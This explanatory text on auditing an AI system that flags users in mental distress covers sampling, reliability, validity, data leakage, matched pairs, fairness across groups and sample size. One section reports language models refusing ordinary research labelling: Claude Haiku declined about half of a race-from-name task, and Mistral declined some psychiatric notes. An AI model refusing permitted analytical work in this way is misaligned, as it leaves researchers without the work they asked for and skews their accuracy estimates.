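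Acting on a flag can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose that 100 flagged users would have gone to hospital without a call, and that the counsellors prevent 40 of these admissions. An audit based on hospital records would count those 40 correct flags as false alarms, so more effective counselling would make the system look less accurate. To avoid this, the auditors interview people before the counsellors call, though an interviewer who finds someone in danger has to get help immediately.

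Interviewing all 20,000 users would cost too much, so the auditors draw random samples of 400 flagged and 400 unflagged users.

| | Users | Interviewed | In distress | Estimated total in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 16,000 | 400 | 15 (3.75%) | 600 |

The estimated sensitivity is 2,400 / 3,000, or 80%. If the auditors pooled the 800 interviews without allowing for the size of each group, they would count 240 of 255 distressed people as flagged, a sensitivity of 94%. Specificity would appear to be 71% instead of about 91%. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe this kind of distortion, which arises when researchers check some people more often than others. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19, and identifying bias* (2021) suggests giving the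 reference test to a random sample if testing everyone isn't practical.

Fifteen missed cases are still too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged people who are distressed is about 2.3% to 6.1%, which would put sensitivity between 71% and 87%. The auditors could narrow this range by interviewing more people who scored just below 60, where misses are likely to be common, and weighting the results to correct for oversampling that group. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling by both score and flag. In its example, about 95% of the postings flagged by an AI label were flagged correctly, but an effect estimated from the labels was nearly 40% too low, mainly because of the cases the label had missed.

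In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Slingshot AI, audited the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. A language model used for screening had flagged all six, along with five others. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with a confidence interval from 54% to 100%.

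Ash had also offered crisis resources in all six conversations. When researchers see no failures in n cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Here the limit is 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of the conversations involved suicide or self-harm, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in about half of those.

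### Repeating the judgement

To test reliability, the auditors run the system again on the same messages, reword its instructions, and try other models. They calculate a correlation and also count how many flags change, because many small changes can occur even when the correlation is very high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model had an intraclass correlation of .935, but its runs agreed exactly only 36% of the time. The differences were mostly small, but in the audited system, a user whose score moves between 58 and 62 gets a call after one run and not after another.

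One useful rewording reverses the question by asking the model to rate how well the user is coping. The model's answers should reverse too, but Li and colleagues list inconsistent handling of reversed questionnaire items among language models' known weaknesses.

Models tend to agree more about who scores higher than about how high the scores should be. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored how much uncertainty was expressed in the same set of calls. The reliability of their average was .90 for the ranking but .65 for the level. A company can use the ranking to choose the 100 users who most need a call. If it uses a fixed threshold of 60 instead, it would have to reset the threshold whenever it replaced the model, because the threshold depends on the level.

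### Whether the score measures distress

The auditors test validity by checking whether the scores agree with other measures of distress (convergent validity), stay fairly separate from measures of other things (discriminant validity), and predict relevant behaviour or outcomes (criterion validity). Suppose the scores correlate at .50 with the interviewers' ratings of distress and at .55 with the number of messages a user sent. Talkative users might be more distressed, but the system might also be measuring talkativeness. The auditors could find out by comparing people who sent about the same number of messages.

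In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test on written answers to personality questions. Every scoring method showed some validity. Fine-tuned language models agreed best with people's self-ratings, and zero-shot models agreed least. Models trained to predict readers' direct evaluations of the answers did much better, with an average correlation of .83. This shows that a model can learn to rate a text as other readers do, but it is weaker evidence that the model can judge the writer, because those readers saw the same text.

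Questions written to bring out a particular trait also gave better results than general ones, because the answers contained more relevant information. A dissertation, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, partly contradicts this, finding that unrelated questions, such as ones about vocational interests, worked about as well for judging personality. The auditors therefore can't know in advance whether messages about homework or recipes contain enough evidence of distress, and they have to test the system on the kinds of messages its users send.

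### Putting texts and questionnaires on one scale

A model's score of 60 out of 100 and a questionnaire score of 10 out of 27 have no common unit. Item response theory provides one by estimating how a person's answers depend on the level of the trait or state. For a yes-or-no question, a common version is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's level of depression, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. b is the level at which yes and no are equally likely, and a measures how sharply the question separates people above b from people below it. If a is 1.5 and b is 1, an average person has an 18% chance of saying yes, and someone one standard deviation above average has a 50% chance.

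Researchers can treat a model's rating of a text as one more question. They first estimate a and b for the questionnaire and hold these values fixed, so that θ keeps its meaning. They then find the values for the text rating that best fit the same people's answers. The amount a yes-or-no question reveals about someone, called its information, is

information = a² × P(yes) × (1 − P(yes))

A question gives the most information about people whose level, θ, is close to the question's difficulty, b. The estimate of θ gets more precise as the total information from all the questions grows, because its standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of that total.

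Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data*, tried this with 693 Chinese high-school students, who answered 19 usable questions about depression, wrote an essay and completed 12 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated each student's 13 texts from 1 to 5 with four prompts. The researchers kept only the most informative rating for each text, because using several could count the same evidence more than once.

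For students whose data wasn't used to build the test, the text ratings added as much information as up to 6.3 average questions. The improved estimates also explained more of the variation in a separate measure of suicidal intent. The gain was equal to 16 questions in a synthetic version of the data, but GPT-4o-mini wrote those texts from profiles that included each person's level of depression, so the texts probably revealed it more clearly than real writing does.

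For the distress system, this method would show at which levels of distress the score is informative. A score could work well for separating contented users from slightly unhappy ones but be nearly useless for deciding who needs a call.

### Answers hidden in the test data

Leakage occurs when test data contain clues that can let a model find the right answer without making the judgement the test is supposed to measure. One source is self-description. If a user writes "my depression is back", the model only has to recognise the word "depression". The same problem arose with the forum users who mentioned their own Myers-Briggs types. Auditors can mask such words and see how far the results fall.

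*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports this test for a combination of three trained models, which sorted social media posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts.

| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All posts, unchanged | .844 |
| All posts, with the names of conditions masked | .753 |
| Only posts that never name a condition | .792 |
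| A classifier that uses only word frequencies, on unchanged posts | .748 |

Masking lowered F1 most for schizophrenia, from .764 to .537, and hardly affected it for suicidal thoughts. The masked posts probably exaggerate the loss, because the models had never seen text with such gaps. The posts that never named a condition are a fairer test. The last row is a baseline that uses only wording, like the comparison Garg used on probes, and it shows that vocabulary alone accounts for much of the success.

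A small drop in score after masking doesn't rule out leakage. In *MATCHA* (2026), masking the names of disorders and other clinical terms lowered macro-F1 only from .953 to .936. But the labels in that collection record which online community someone belonged to, and masking clinical terms leaves the community's usual topics in the text.

Leakage also occurs when the training and test data contain related texts. The collection in *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* included 113,081 altered copies of posts, made by swapping or deleting words. After a random split, half of the test posts were related to a training post. A standard search for near-duplicates flagged 29% of the test posts, but 30% of the rest were still related to a training post. The researchers solved this by splitting the original posts first and keeping only the copies of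 training posts. The paper also describes an earlier study in which a similar correction lowered macro-F1 from about .96 to .67.

For conversations, the auditors need to keep all of a person's messages in either the training data or the test data. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of 66 studies in which at least six had the same people in both sets, and another 16 didn't give enough detail to tell. Ishikawa and Duke also tested published systems on new collections. One system had an F1 of about .95 on the Chinese interviews it was developed on and a macro-F1 of .27 on another Chinese collection. It still ranked people in the second collection somewhat better than chance, so part of the problem was its threshold. The company's results on forum posts are similarly weak evidence of how its own system performs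 on its users.

The chatbot's replies could also reveal the answer. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* that models could often detect depression using only the interviewer's scripted questions. If the company's system reads whole conversations, the auditors should also run it on the chatbot's half alone. If the flags are still mostly right, the system may be relying on replies such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this".

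### Matched pairs

The auditors test whether dialect affects the flags by running the system on two versions of the same messages, one in standard English and one in a dialect. They don't need a reference standard, since both versions describe the same situation. Suppose they run 1,000 pairs, and the system flags only the standard version in 45 pairs and only the dialect version in 15. The flag rates differ by 3 percentage points, but the judgement changed in 60 pairs. If dialect made no difference, those 60 should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Some flags change even between identical runs, so the auditors also run each version twice to measure how often that happens.

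Matched-pair tests are good at showing that a cue causes a difference, but artificial cues can be unrealistic or ambiguous. A message translated into a dialect may not sound like anything a speaker of that dialect would write, and a name can suggest age and class as well as race. The cues also miss many differences in how people express distress. If members of one group write about headaches and sleepless nights more often than sadness, a system could overlook distress in many of them and still pass every matched-pair test. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. Ash's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, which someone writing test messages would be unlikely to think of.

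Pairs taken from real speech avoid some of these problems. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to sort passages from each person's interview by how much they discussed symptoms, then compared the passages that did so a lot with those that did so little. Across 275 people, the text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the passages about symptoms, although each person's depression label was the same for both kinds of passage. Talk about symptoms is useful evidence, but the result suggests that the model would often miss a depressed person who was talking about something else.

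### When a model doesn't answer

A model may refuse to score some messages, and leaving these out of the results can make it look more accurate than it is. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) show this in *Who Gets Counted?* with a different judgement, guessing people's race from their names. They compared the guesses with the race that 17,998 North Carolina voters had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed correctly for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only 50.5% of the full sample and refused or answered "Unknown" for nearly all the rest.

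share of all voters labelled correctly = share labelled × accuracy when labelled = 0.505 × 0.893 ≈ 45.1%

An older tool called pyethnicity labelled every voter and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters whom both labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0% and Haiku scored 89.3%. Haiku's apparent advantage therefore came from answering the easier cases. Haiku labelled only a quarter of the Black voters, and correctly labelled 16.8% of all Black voters.

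The missing answers also distorted the estimated age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older on average, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues attributed about 1.6 years of the error to wrong labels and the other 4.4 to which voters Haiku labeled. Haiku had answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. When the researchers used pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels, the error nearly disappeared.

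Haiku's refusals also depended on the request. With one wording, it refused to label 99% of names. Adding the voter's county should have made the task easier, but it reduced the share of names Haiku labelled to 31.1%.

The distress system could have the same problem if it tends to refuse messages that describe self-harm explicitly, as Mistral did with some psychiatric notes. Dropping the refused messages would remove many of the most serious cases from the audit. The auditors should instead report the share of users who got a score, the accuracy for those users, and the accuracy for all users, counting a missing score as a missed case.

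### Error rates by group

Half of the company's users are under 40, and the auditors find that distress is twice as common among them as among older users. In both groups, the system identifies 80% of distressed users, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Older users | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In distress | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
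| Wrongly flagged | 533 | 1,067 |
| Not in distress | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 5.9% | 13.3% |

A younger user who is not in distress is more than twice as likely to get an unneeded call. This follows from the other figures, whatever the model or the threshold. Let p be the base rate in a group, TPR the true positive rate (another name for sensitivity), FPR the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) and PPV the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags TPR × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

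[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a positive predictive value of 0.6, the false positive rate is 1/9 × 2/3 × 0.8 = 5.9% at a base rate of 10%, and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.8 = 13.3% at a base rate of 20%.

All three measures reflect a reasonable idea of fairness. Equal sensitivity gives distressed people in both groups the same chance of getting help. Equal positive predictive values mean that a flag is equally likely to be right in either group. Equal false positive rates give people who aren't distressed the same risk of a false alarm. But if base rates differ, a system that catches anyone can equalize all three only if it never raises a false alarm. If the company kept sensitivity at 80% and lowered the younger group's false positive rate to 5.9%, about 77% of flags for younger users would be right, compared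 with 60% for older users.

The company has to decide which measure matters most, and the choice should depend on what a flag leads to. If a flag only leads to an offer of a phone call, a higher miss rate in one group is probably the worse unfairness. If it could bring the police, equal false positive rates would matter much more.

The interviewers may also have been quicker to see distress in younger people, just as the clinicians in the earlier schizophrenia example diagnosed one group too often. If so, part of the difference in base rates is an error.

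### How many people an audit needs

Small audits often can't detect unfairness. Suppose that the true false positive rates are 5% in one group and 8% in another. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none (5% significance). The number of people without distress they need in each group is approximately

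n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,050

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two rates. Because the difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number needed.

The auditors don't know in advance who is in distress. If they sampled users at random, they would have to interview about 1,170 people in a group where 10% are in distress and 1,310 in a group where 20% are, so their 800 interviews would be far too few.

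Differences in sensitivity are even harder to detect when the condition is rare. Telling a sensitivity of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 distressed people per group. At a base rate of 10%, finding that many takes about 2,900 randomly selected interviews per group. Conversations about suicide or self-harm made up 1% of Stamatis and colleagues' random sample, and at that rate clinicians would have to read about 29,000 conversations per group.

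Comparisons between systems have the same problem. Ishikawa and Duke tried 96 versions of a depression detector on a widely used test with only 56 people. The version that did best on that test had ranked 41st on the other 219 people in the collection. When they repeatedly resampled the 56 people, it came first only 32% of the time.
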